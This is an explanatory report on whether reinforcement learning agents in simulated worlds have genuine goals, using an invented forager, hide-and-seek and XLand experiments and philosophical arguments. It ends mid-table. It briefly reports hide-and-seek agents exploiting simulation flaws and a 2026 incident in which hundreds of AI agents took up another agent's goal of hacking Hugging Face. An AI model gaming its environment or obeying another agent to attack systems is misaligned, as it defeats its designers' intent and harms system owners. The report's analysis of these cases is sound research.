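# Whether simulated environments with rewards and survival pressure produce reinforcement learning agents with genuine goals

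## What rewards, policies and goals are

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, its behaviour is given a numerical score, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers often run this training in simulated worlds, many of them like games, where the program (the "agent") can win points, find food, run out of energy or get killed. Agents trained this way can look purposeful, and people say that they want to win or are trying to stay alive. People dispute whether such descriptions are true, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use words like "goal" and "reward" in several senses.

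The rest of this report uses one invented example, a forager that lives on a small grid. It loses 1 unit of energy with each step and dies when its energy reaches 0. Each berry gives it 5 units of energy and 1 reward, and it can store any amount of energy. During training, all berries are red and nothing else is red, and the forager can see a counter of its total reward so far.

### The training loop

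At each step the forager receives an *observation*, here what it can see of the grid and the counter, and takes an *action*, such as moving to the next square. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, changes in response, and the training process assigns a reward of 1 if the forager has just eaten a berry and 0 otherwise. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. If the forager dies, the episode ends and it receives no further reward.

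The *policy* is the trained system that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a separate learning algorithm adjusts. In the notation of Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy computes an action from the agent's internal state, while the algorithm computes new parameters from the old ones, the state, the action and the reward. Reward is therefore an input to the algorithm, but it need not be an input to the policy. Without its counter, the forager would never observe a reward, and rewards would only change its parameters. Once training had stopped, the policy would keep choosing moves in the same way, even though nobody was computing a reward. The example deliberately includes a visible counter so that reward is one of the things a policy could respond to.

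Most algorithms aim at more than the next reward. They aim at the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less. If γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1, the return at time t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Murphy calculates that with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the faster route has a slightly higher value. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. The discount can also be read as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step.

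The *value* of a situation is the return an agent can expect from there, given its policy. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the forager could be in either of two places on the grid. In the first, it eats a berry at once and then starves before finding another, so the value is 1. In the second, it gets nothing now but eats berries three, four and five steps later and none after that, so the value is 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59 = 1.98. The second place gives less immediate reward but has almost twice the value. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which is not rewarding but has value because it leads to a cup of coffee.

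Staying alive, like the coffee beans, earns the forager no reward in itself, but a dead forager can't earn any more reward, so training favours policies that avoid starvation. This is a case of *survival pressure*, meaning any arrangement in which an agent that fails to maintain itself is removed, stops earning reward or leaves no descendants.

Algorithms differ in how they use rewards to improve behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the standard division between *model-based* methods, which use a model of how the environment behaves, and *model-free* methods, which rely on trial and error alone. Q-learning, a common model-free method, keeps an estimate of future return for each action in each situation. After every step it shifts the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action now available. Suppose that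 all the forager's estimates start at 0, that γ is 0.9 and that each update covers half the distance. The first time the forager steps onto a berry, the estimate for that step rises to 0.5. The next time it comes the same way, the estimate for the step before rises to 0.225, which is half of 0.9 × 0.5. Over repeated visits, the estimates rise for steps further back along the path, until the forager walks to the berry from far away without ever needing to predict where a step will take it.

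A model-based forager learns to predict the consequences of its actions (this move leads to that square, eating a berry adds energy) and uses those predictions to plan. If someone moves the berries and the model registers the change, the forager can take a new route at once. A simple Q-learner that stores its estimates square by square must first walk the old route and find no berries, probably many times. This difference matters for goals because finding a new route to the same end is much of what people mean by pursuing something. But "model-based" and "model-free" describe the training method, and a large network trained by a model-free method might still have learned to predict consequences internally.

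### Reward, intention, fitness and goal

Textbooks commonly define an agent's goal as the maximisation of reward, and the claim that every goal can take this form is called the reward hypothesis. The definition is convenient for engineering, but it makes the question of this report trivial, since every reinforcement learning agent then has a goal by definition. Asking the question properly requires separating four things that the textbook definition conflates.

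The *reward signal* is the number that the training process assigns. The *designer's intention* is what the person who set up the training hoped to get. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the usual practical case as a designer using a signal to convey a purpose to a separate learning agent. The signal usually fits more than one purpose. Someone who wanted berries picked could have written the forager's reward, and so could someone who wanted to model animal survival.

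A designer's goal and the reward given to the agent can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird in three short dead-end corridors, with one worm at a time hidden at the end of one of them. The designer's goal was to maximise the number of worms eaten. In one experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on the same square. Birds rewarded only for eating worms ate about 0.000009 per step, far fewer than birds that moved at random (0.006). The best reward found in the search was mostly for something other than eating. It put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions that the bird had not taken recently from its current location, and birds given this reward ate 0.0745 worms per step. Sorg and colleagues attribute this to the bird's limitations and conjecture that an agent with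 unlimited resources would gain nothing from such a substitution. In a companion experiment, the bird could see everything and only its planning depth varied. There, the advantage vanished once the bird could plan eight steps ahead.

*Fitness* is the number of copies or descendants that an agent leaves in a simulated population. The forager has no offspring, so it has no fitness until someone puts it in a world where well-fed foragers multiply. Fitness need not match reward either, even when the reward is chosen to maximise fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used a score for an agent's whole lifetime as a stand-in for fitness. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and gained one point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water brought no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not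 eat. Singh and his colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and measured how much fitness agents accumulated under each. Many did better than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. A larger penalty for thirst did not help, because agents that gained too much from not being thirsty neglected to eat.

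Biologists and philosophers often describe the same split as one between *terminal* goals, pursued for themselves, and *instrumental* goals, pursued because they help with another goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) calls surviving long enough to replicate an organism's terminal goal, and counts regulating temperature or acidity among its instrumental goals. This fairly describes what natural selection has favoured, but it doesn't follow that a bacterium pursues replication. In the vocabulary used here, replication is the bacterium's fitness, and what its goals are is a separate question.

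An agent's own goal, or *learned goal*, is an outcome that its trained policy brings about by varied means and would still pursue if its situation changed. Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a heart has a function and can perform it well or badly, but that this does not make it an agent with goals. A thermostat comes closer, but it fails when its situation changes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat then turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps it running. It held the temperature steady only as long as the machinery around it stayed the same. A system that kept succeeding after many such rewirings would need to keep track of what causes what.

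A learned goal may or may not coincide with the reward. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes in passing that a trained agent might not internalise the reward function as its goal, and Levine says that it often does not, especially where conditions after training differ from those during it. Older papers can use the word "goal" differently. When Sorg and colleagues write of the agent's goals, they mean the reward that the designer gives it. Their experiment was not designed to test whether their bird had a goal in the stricter sense, or whether that goal was worms or novelty.

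### Four descriptions of one forager

Suppose training has gone well, and the forager moves around the grid from berry to berry and rarely starves. Someone who has watched every training episode could describe its behavior in at least four ways: it approaches red things, it seeks food, it keeps itself alive, or it seeks reward.

All four fit because, of any two routes that take equally long, the one with more berries scores higher on every measure. After t steps and n berries, the forager's energy is its starting energy minus t plus 5n, the counter reads n, and the forager has reached n red things and eaten n meals. For example, twenty steps and six berries leave it with 10 more units of energy than it started with and 6 on the counter. Energy also has no upper limit. If it did, an agent concerned only with survival might stop eating when full, while one that sought reward would carry on.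 Without a limit, each berry adds five more steps of life however much energy the forager has stored, so an observer can't tell these two agents apart even if the forager gorges.

If the four were written out as exact quantities to maximise, each with its own discount, they could imply different choices between a risky detour, with a few quick berries and an early death, and a longer life with less food. The example assumes that training offered no such choices, which researchers would have to check in a real experiment.

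The descriptions differ a good deal in what they attribute to the forager. Approaching red things might take only a reflex, in which red on the left triggers a move to the left. *Reward-seeking*, as used here, takes much more, because beliefs about what is rewarded must guide the forager's behaviour. Behaving in ways that earn reward is not enough, since every successful policy does that. Each description also needs a matching set of beliefs. A forager that seeks food heads for a berry because it believes red objects are edible, while one that seeks reward heads for the same berry because it believes red objects raise the counter. More generally, Levine states that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, and that without further assumptions nobody can recover both from behaviour alone, even in principle.

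Saying that the reward was *for* berries doesn't show which policy the forager learned, because all four would have collected the same reward in every training episode. The reward therefore could not have led the algorithm to favor one over another. If the forager ended up with one of the four, something else determined which, perhaps how easily the network could learn each pattern. More training on the same grid would only add episodes that fit all four descriptions. Telling them apart requires separating features that always occurred together in training, for example with a blue berry or a red stone.

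### What "genuine" asks

Asking whether the forager has a *genuine* goal raises two questions. The first is whether it has a goal at all. The second is whether that goal, if it has one, is its own or belongs to the person who wrote the reward.

The two questions can have different answers. A forager that runs on a red-to-the-left reflex fails the first question, so the second doesn't arise. A forager that plans its way to food around every obstacle passes the first easily, but a sceptic can still object that the programmer put the goal there. Levine considers a blunter form of this objection, that software cannot have goals because the goal belongs solely to the human operator. Levine accepts it for calculators and compilers, but replies that the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, is increasingly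 useful for AI agents. Levine also cites a hacking incident in July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of breaking into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after getting it from another AI agent rather than a human. The incident is evidence against the claim that the goal must be the operator's. It is weaker evidence that the goal was the agents' own, since it still came from outside them.

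Each question needs different evidence. For the first, researchers can change an agent's circumstances and see which outcome it still brings about, or look inside the network for a state that represents an outcome and steers the agent towards it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines both approaches and concludes that neither can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a positive result indicates only how well some formal model fits the system. That may be right, but it is a less serious problem than it seems, because a model can fit badly. If the forager walks past a blue berry to reach a red stone, the model that says it seeks food has made a wrong prediction, regardless of who is observing.

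The answer to the second question depends more on the agent's history, including who, if anyone, wrote the reward and whether the policy pursues what that person intended. In some simulations, the reward function itself evolves. The answer also depends on what makes a goal an agent's own, which is a philosophical question. Two people could agree on every parameter in the forager's network and every step of its training and still disagree about whether finding food is the forager's goal or the programmer's.

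## What agents learn in competitive and open-ended game worlds

The forager's grid is so simple that a reflex could do well there. In a richer world, an agent might have to remember where food was, plan a route and outwit competitors. A policy that could do all this would be harder to dismiss as a set of reflexes. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) extend this idea and hypothesize that all the abilities people associate with intelligence, including language and social skill, can arise as means of getting more reward.

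### The argument from rich environments

Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel whose only reward is freedom from hunger. To avoid hunger, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. A designer would not need to include memory or deception in the reward, because the environment makes them necessary. A more arbitrary reward might have the same effect. An agent that got 1 point for each round pebble would need to tell pebbles from other objects and find its way to beaches. It could collect more by understanding tides, persuading people to help or founding a pebble-collecting company. Silver and colleagues also suggest survival and battery life as rewards, and expect that an agent would need a wide variety of subgoals to maximise either.

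Part of this hypothesis is close to a tautology. If nobody can master an environment without memory, then a policy that masters it must have memory. But whether trial and error would find such a policy is an empirical question. Silver and colleagues call their hypothesis a conjecture, offer no guarantee about how much experience learning would take, and accept that someone could construct environments in which it fails. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no reward before the final move. It learned to combine openings, tactics and endgame play, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis almost meaninglessly vague and says that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. That is a little harsh, given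 AlphaZero, but Silver and colleagues admit that their examples are far narrower than anything an animal faces.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it only explains agents' abilities. The paper deliberately considers the problem an agent has to solve and not what the agent is like inside. It also predicts that many different rewards will produce similar abilities. If rewards for reducing hunger and for collecting pebbles both lead to memory, planning and bluffing, observing these abilities reveals little about whether the agent pursues food, pebbles or reward. The abilities do matter to whether it has any goal at all, since bringing about an outcome by varied means usually takes some memory and planning.

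In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument to the era of large language models. They object that a system trained to imitate people, or to please human raters who judge an action before seeing its consequences, can't discover strategies that people fail to appreciate. They propose computing rewards from measured consequences instead. If a user asked to get fitter, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts, and the user's satisfaction would help correct the formula. Agents would learn from one long stream of experience, so they could work towards outcomes months away. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents, trained in simulators, never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

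Sutton distinguishes reinforcement learning from imitation by whether the learner has a goal. In a 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he calls having a goal the essence of intelligence and argues that large language models have none. Patel suggests that their goal is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Sutton replies that this isn't a goal because the predictions don't change the world, including which tokens arrive. He makes an exception for mathematics, where a model can have the goal of finding a proof.

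Sutton's test is mainly a test of the training set-up. A system passes if something in its interactions with the world determines which actions were right. Reward does this, so every reinforcement learning agent passes, as it does under the textbook definition, and the test can't settle whether a policy has a learned goal. Failing the test doesn't show that a policy lacks a goal either, because a model that copied people closely enough might also copy the way they persist towards an outcome despite obstacles.

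### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game of hide-and-seek simulated at OpenAI. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a space with walls, rooms, 3 to 9 movable boxes and 2 ramps. At each step, the hiders get 1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything. Agents also lose 10 for straying too far from the play area, but they get no direct reward for moving boxes or ramps.

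The agents learn by playing against each other, so whenever one team improves, the other faces a harder game. Six strategies appeared in order:

| Games played so far (approximate) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use ramps to get over the shelter walls |
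| 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage. Agents can ride boxes only because the simulation lets them push themselves along while gripping the box beneath them, even when their feet are off the ground. The agents found other flaws in the simulation too, and some hiders fled the play area, shielding themselves with boxes. One would expect this behavior from policies shaped by the score rather than by the designers' intentions.

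Building a shelter looks very much like an instrumental goal. Hiders do it before any action can earn reward, and the shelter helps them only later, by blocking the seekers' view. The walls and starting positions change from game to game, so a memorised sequence of moves would fail. When seekers learned to use ramps, hiders learned to take the ramps away, as if the shelter served a further end.

But that last change took about ten million games. The algorithm altered the policy because hiders who left ramps lying around did badly, which doesn't show that any hider worked out during a game what a ramp could do. A policy can also take unrewarded preparatory steps without representing what they are for, since training could attach value to moving boxes much as Q-learning attached it to the forager's early steps towards a berry. Transparent boxes would help to test whether an agent is trying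 to stay unseen or has only a habit of enclosing itself. An agent trying to stay unseen should abandon a shelter if it can see the seekers through the wall, while one acting from habit should carry on building.

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents' skills carried over to new tasks. They reset the last layers of the trained networks, trained them further on five tasks, and compared them with networks that started from scratch and networks that had first learned to seek novelty. The hide-and-seek networks did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seekers at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight.

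The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek networks reached the same final reward as networks trained from scratch but took slightly longer, which is odd given how much they had practiced building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the rest of the network for further training to reuse them. The result is evidence against a general shelter-building skill. It is weaker evidence about goals, because an agent that builds in order to stay hidden has no reason to protect a cylinder.

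### XLand and later agents

As DeepMind (2021) points out, AlphaZero had to train separately on each game, and the hide-and-seek agents had the same limitation. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, tried to train a single agent for a universe of games called XLand. A program generates three-dimensional worlds of floors, ramps and coloured objects, and each player gets a goal built from simple relations such as *holding*, *seeing* or *near*, for example to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A game lasts 900 steps, and a player receives a reward of 1 for every step at which its goal is satisfied.

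An XLand agent's policy receives the view from the agent's position, a signal about what the agent is holding, and an encoded description of its goal. It doesn't receive the reward, so the agent has to judge from the scene whether it has succeeded, whereas the forager could watch its counter.

According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps. Stooke and colleagues then tested the agent on 11,746 tasks held out of training. It earned some reward in 95% of them. The rest were impossible even for a human, mostly because they required the agent to make an opponent hold something or stand on a particular floor.

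The agent needs only one rewarded step out of 900 to earn some reward, so a stricter measure compares it with the best mixture of trained agents available for each game. Its median score on that measure was 112%, and it scored at least 82% in nine cases out of ten. Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything in training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agent satisfied its goal in these tasks for an average of 585 of the 900 steps, which is at least 65% of the best possible result.

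Stooke and colleagues also describe single episodes in detail. In one, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that no ramp led to, a layout that could not occur in training. It moved around looking for a way up and began throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it to the pyramid. In another episode, it had to arrange three cubes so that the black and yellow cubes were both near the purple one but not near each other. It shuffled them for most of a minute and stopped once the arrangement was right, although it received no reward signal indicating this.

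The cube example is better evidence of a learned goal than the ramp example, because the agent kept changing the scene until it matched the description and then left it alone. The ramp example is more striking, but luck may have played a large part in it. Stooke and colleagues allow that the agent may simply throw things when it doesn't know what else to do.

In a third episode, the agent was taking a black pyramid to an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere and put the pyramid beside the sphere instead, which also satisfied its goal. This is harder to interpret as a learned choice between means, because Stooke and colleagues built the comparison into the network. One component uses value estimates learned from reward to compare the ways of satisfying the goal, and switches to a better one.

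A later DeepMind paper, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), describes an agent that learns within a task. The agent has a large memory and was trained on a vast range of tasks, with an automatic curriculum that favoured those at the edge of its ability. When given an unfamiliar three-dimensional problem, it experiments, uses what it finds, and solves the problem within minutes, about as fast as people do. It can also learn from being shown a solution. Its parameters stay fixed throughout. The hide-and-seek agents needed millions of games of retraining to develop a new response to an obstacle, but this agent's policy finds one without retraining, which is much closer to pursuing an outcome by varied means.

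DeepMind has since moved on to agents such as SIMA 2, which Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) present as a generalist for virtual worlds. SIMA 2 is a less clean test of what reward teaches because it builds on Gemini, Google's language model, which had already learned a great deal from human text. Its competence in an unfamiliar world could come from that text as easily as from training in games.

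### A goal, or many narrow responses?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the agents have goals. The XLand agent may have a large stock of narrow responses, such as approaching whatever object the goal mentions, freezing anything that looks like a ramp, and throwing things when stuck. Two hundred billion training steps are enough to learn many such responses, and no single episode could rule this explanation out.

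The breadth of the agent's success is the best argument against this reading. XLand has 12 kinds of movable object, which form 66 pairs that a goal could require to be near each other. The test games involve up to six different relations, and there are about 91 million ways to choose six of those pairs, before counting players, floors or the layout of the world. The agent trained on 700,000 games, so it can't have a stored response for each possible game. Its responses must combine in some systematic way that depends on the outcome described. A policy that changes an unfamiliar scene until it matches a new description has a learned goal in the sense used here, even if its parts are simple.

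This reply is convincing for XLand but doesn't extend far beyond it, because the main test tasks came from much the same generator as the training tasks, with the same objects, relations and gadgets. The ramp episode went beyond those tasks, but a single episode doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. Some of the agent's behaviour also fits the sceptic's view better. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, an opponent always went for the yellow one. The agent learned to steal the yellow sphere but never deliberately looked for the purple one, which would have beaten yellow. In another game, agents with more training increasingly avoided conflict by taking the sphere their opponent didn't want, even though this did not necessarily increase their average reward. That looks like a habit carried over from games where it had increased reward.

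Sutton is more pessimistic about transfer in general. He tells Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", and that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers have tinkered until it did. Taken literally, the first claim is hard to reconcile with XLand, but the experiments of Stooke and colleagues support much of the second. When they stopped selecting training tasks to suit the agent's current ability, performance fell by about 65%. When they also removed an early exploration reward, the agents learned nothing useful. The final agent's breadth depended a good deal on human design, and a simple reward in a large world would not have produced it on its own.

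There is also some doubt about whether any simulated world is rich enough to support the argument of *Reward is enough*. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton still calls having a goal a central part of the mind, but says that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" beside the real thing. The interviewer objects that some self-driving car companies have trained mainly in simulation with good results. Javed, Sutton's co-founder at the company Oak Lab, answers that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators, and says he would prefer agents to learn their own models of the world. Because Sutton co-wrote *Reward is enough*, his doubt about simulators is a serious one for anyone who hopes game worlds will support its argument.

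These worlds also put agents under very little survival pressure. A hider that is seen loses reward but keeps playing, and an XLand player removed by an opponent returns after three seconds. Copies of stronger XLand agents replaced weaker ones during training, but a policy received no information about this and could avoid replacement only by playing well.

It is still unclear whose goals these are, because the designers defined the reward in both hide-and-seek and XLand (in some other simulations the reward itself evolves), and in XLand they also wrote the goals. An XLand agent receives reward exactly when it satisfies the goal it has been given, so an agent that pursued the goal would behave the same as one that tried to infer what would be rewarded. If the same network is given the opposite goal, it works to undo what it did before. Likewise, the hide-and-seek agents all share one set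 of parameters and each observes which team it is on, so whether an agent hides or seeks depends on a label that the experimenters assign.

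## Philosophical arguments about whose goal it is when a designer writes the reward

An XLand agent goes after a purple pyramid because its designers described one to it, and it knows how because they rewarded it for satisfying such descriptions. One argument holds that such an agent has no purposes of its own and only carries out its designers' purposes. This argument is older than modern reinforcement learning. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines that learn may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee. Arthur Samuel, who had written a draughts program that improved with practice, disagreed in the journal *Science* later that year. He wrote that a machine's apparent intentions are "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from them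 by the programmer's rules (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*).

### The designer objection

Applied to reinforcement learning, Samuel's view becomes an argument with three premises:

1. The designer chooses the reward.
2. The agent does whatever raises the reward.
3. If a person chooses a quantity and a system does whatever raises it, the purpose of the system's behaviour belongs to that person and not to the system.
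4. So the purpose of the agent's behaviour belongs to the designer and not to the agent.

People who make this objection usually state the first two premises and leave the third unspoken.

The first premise is usually true, but a designer can choose a reward without choosing a purpose. Hamidi and Deacon trace the rewards of artificial learners back to engineers' decisions, and they also note that engineers sometimes let one program set tasks for another, or generate extra objectives at random with no interpretable principle in mind. If an engineer uses a random network to set the forager's rewards, the engineer has chosen a procedure, and it is hard to say what purpose the forager could have inherited. In some simulations, the reward evolves and nobody writes it. Even an ordinary reward can serve several purposes. Under the third premise, the forager would have one purpose if its designer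 wanted berries and another if the designer wanted to model animal survival, even though the forager itself would be the same.

The second premise can mean that training favours policies that earn more reward, which is how the algorithms work. It can also mean that the trained agent will do whatever earns more reward in any situation it understands. The argument needs this stronger reading, which is an empirical claim and may be false. If the forager walks past a blue berry that would have earned it a reward to reach a worthless red stone, it doesn't do whatever earns more reward. There are also mathematical reasons to doubt that training must produce an agent that does.

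The only exception Samuel allowed was an "infrequent case of malfunctioning". A forager that finds its way around new obstacles to one red stone after another is doing something well that nobody asked for, which is different from malfunctioning as a jammed lock does. That alone doesn't give the forager a goal of its own, since a badly designed bridge can also sway in ways its engineer never intended without anyone thinking it has a plan.

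The third premise is the weakest. A farmer breeds and trains a sheepdog to gather sheep, and the dog seems to want to gather them too. The farmer and the dog can share a goal, so a designer's having a goal doesn't show that the agent lacks it. The objector can reply that the dog already had wants when its training began, whereas the forager started with random parameters. But the dog got those earlier wants from evolution and breeding, which raises the question of whether any creature's motives originate with the creature.

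### The reply from origins

People do not choose their first motives. Evolution gave them hunger and the fear of falling, and parents and teachers shaped much of the rest, yet a person's hunger is still their own. If a purpose belonged to someone else whenever it came from outside, people would have no purposes of their own either.

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) gives the best-known version of this reply. It describes someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must hibernate until 2401. A capsule in a fixed place could not move out of the way if someone decided to build a motorway there, so the traveller builds a giant robot to carry it. Because the traveller will be asleep, the robot must find energy, anticipate danger, bargain with rival robots and make its own plans. Some of those plans may go against the traveller's interests, and another robot might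 persuade it to give up its mission.

Dennett's opponents, including the philosophers John Searle and Jerry Fodor, hold that such a robot could have only *derived intentionality*, meaning that its states would mean something, or aim at something, only because of what its makers intended. They hold that human minds have original intentionality. Dennett replies that humans are in the same position as the robot, because organisms are survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes, a description he takes from the biologist Richard Dawkins. He argues that if being built to serve something else makes the robot's purposes derived, human purposes are derived too.

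One counter-reply is that designers have intentions and evolution does not. Dennett concedes that genes can't represent or plan anything and that natural selection has no foresight. He answers that selection can still favour a design for one reason rather than another, as when it favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because of their rhythm. That may be enough to say what hearts are for, but it doesn't fully restore the parallel, because under the third premise the purpose belongs to the person who chose it, and evolution involves no such person.

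Upbringing is a harder case for the objector, because parents have intentions. A couple who want a violinist may raise a child who loves the violin, and the love is still the child's. The objector could fairly reply that parents influence a child who already has wants and can resist, while a designer sets the whole reward. But this changes the objection to one about how much control the designer had.

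The counter-reply also has an awkward consequence. Two foragers could have the same parameters and training history even if an engineer wrote the reward for one and a random number generator happened to produce an identical reward for the other. If a designer's intention is what matters, only the second forager can have a goal of its own, although both would treat a blue berry the same way.

Someone might accept this because an object's history can affect its function. Dennett describes a drinks machine built to accept US quarters. Panama had some quarter-balboa coins that such machines could not distinguish from quarters, so an owner there could choose the same machine for its ability to detect balboas. A US quarter would then count as a fake, although nothing inside the machine had changed. This is a plausible account of what the machine is for, but what something is for can differ from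 what it pursues. A couple may have a child so that someone will inherit the farm, and the child may have no interest in farming.

Deciding whether the forager's goal is its own therefore requires an account of what it means to have a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered several, and they disagree about the forager.

### Learning as the source of goals

Fred Dretske, whose theory both Dennett and Butlin discuss, held that learning can make behaviour an agent's own. Butlin illustrates the theory with a bird much like the forager. The bird pecks at red pellets while exploring and finds them tasty. Learning then links pecking to an internal state that occurs when red pellets are in view. The link forms partly because that state accompanies red pellets, so Dretske says that the state has come to represent them and that the bird now acts on a thought. Even if the designer of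 a learning machine foresaw such a link, it would still come from the machine's own encounters with the world.

Dretske accepted this consequence for machines, at least in a letter that Dennett quotes. He wrote that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it could not have it when it was created. Elsewhere, according to Butlin, he argued that artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Machine learning has made the second position hard to defend.

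Fodor objected that the theory needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can misrepresent things. Machine learning often has such a line, at the point when engineers stop updating the parameters. But they may stop because the budget has run out, which is a poor reason to treat a response to a red stone as part of learning before that point and as a mistake after it.

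Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from correctly labelled pictures. It developed internal patterns that correlated with pandas, and training connected them to the output "panda" because of that correlation. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. In this kind of learning, called *supervised learning*, the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the outputs don't affect which input comes next. Reinforcement learning differs in both respects.

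Butlin addresses this by requiring a learning process sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and must promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Q-learning does both, since it raises the estimated value of an unrewarded step that leads towards a berry, so the forager counts as an agent on Butlin's account. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally doesn't, because its choices don't change its situation.

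On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. Engineers could record the forager's best move in every situation and use supervised learning to train a copy that moved identically. Butlin would deny that the copy was an agent. The value of reaching a berry explains why the recorded moves were good, but the copy's training took no account of that value. A forager whose parameters have been frozen still counts as an agent on this account, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning.

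This is a reasonable answer to the designer objection. The designer decides what counts as reward, but the effects of the forager's own moves explain why it makes them. However, the account gives the forager a goal only in a thin sense. Butlin says the account isn't meant to describe having a goal in mind, or the psychological difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. A forager that learned a red-to-the-left reflex by Q-learning would have a goal in this sense, and so would foragers that seek red things, food, survival or reward. The account makes cumulative reward the standard for judging all of them, but it doesn't predict which would eat a blue berry.

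Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search forward through a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. A planning forager represents the fact that stepping east leads to a berry, which is a reason to step east, whereas the simple Q-learner has only a number attached to "east". *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a similar requirement for agency itself, defining an agent as something that can model what would follow from its possible actions. That would rule out a forager that only looked up its estimates, but not a network that had learned to predict consequences internally.

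In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung doubts that forward search is enough for a system to act for reasons. Dung thinks the system needs beliefs it can combine flexibly and revise, and probably also the ability to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. The planning forager can't consider whether berries are worth having, and neither can most animals. Dung's own examples of beings that act for reasons are humans and "perhaps intelligent animals". This standard is sensible for reasons but too strict for goals, since a cat can want to get through a door without reflecting on whether it should.

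### Goals as the best explanation

For Dennett, the intentional stance is more than a convenience. If it successfully predicts what a system does, then the system has the goal in question, and there is no deeper fact to discover. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a version of this idea into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two explanations of its path. On the first, the triangle is a *device*, which chooses each move by reacting to the square in front of it and to its last move. On the second, it is an *agent* heading for one of the balloons by the best route, with occasional errors. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

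P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that an explanation assigned to the moves. A lower score is better, and a gap of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1.

| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
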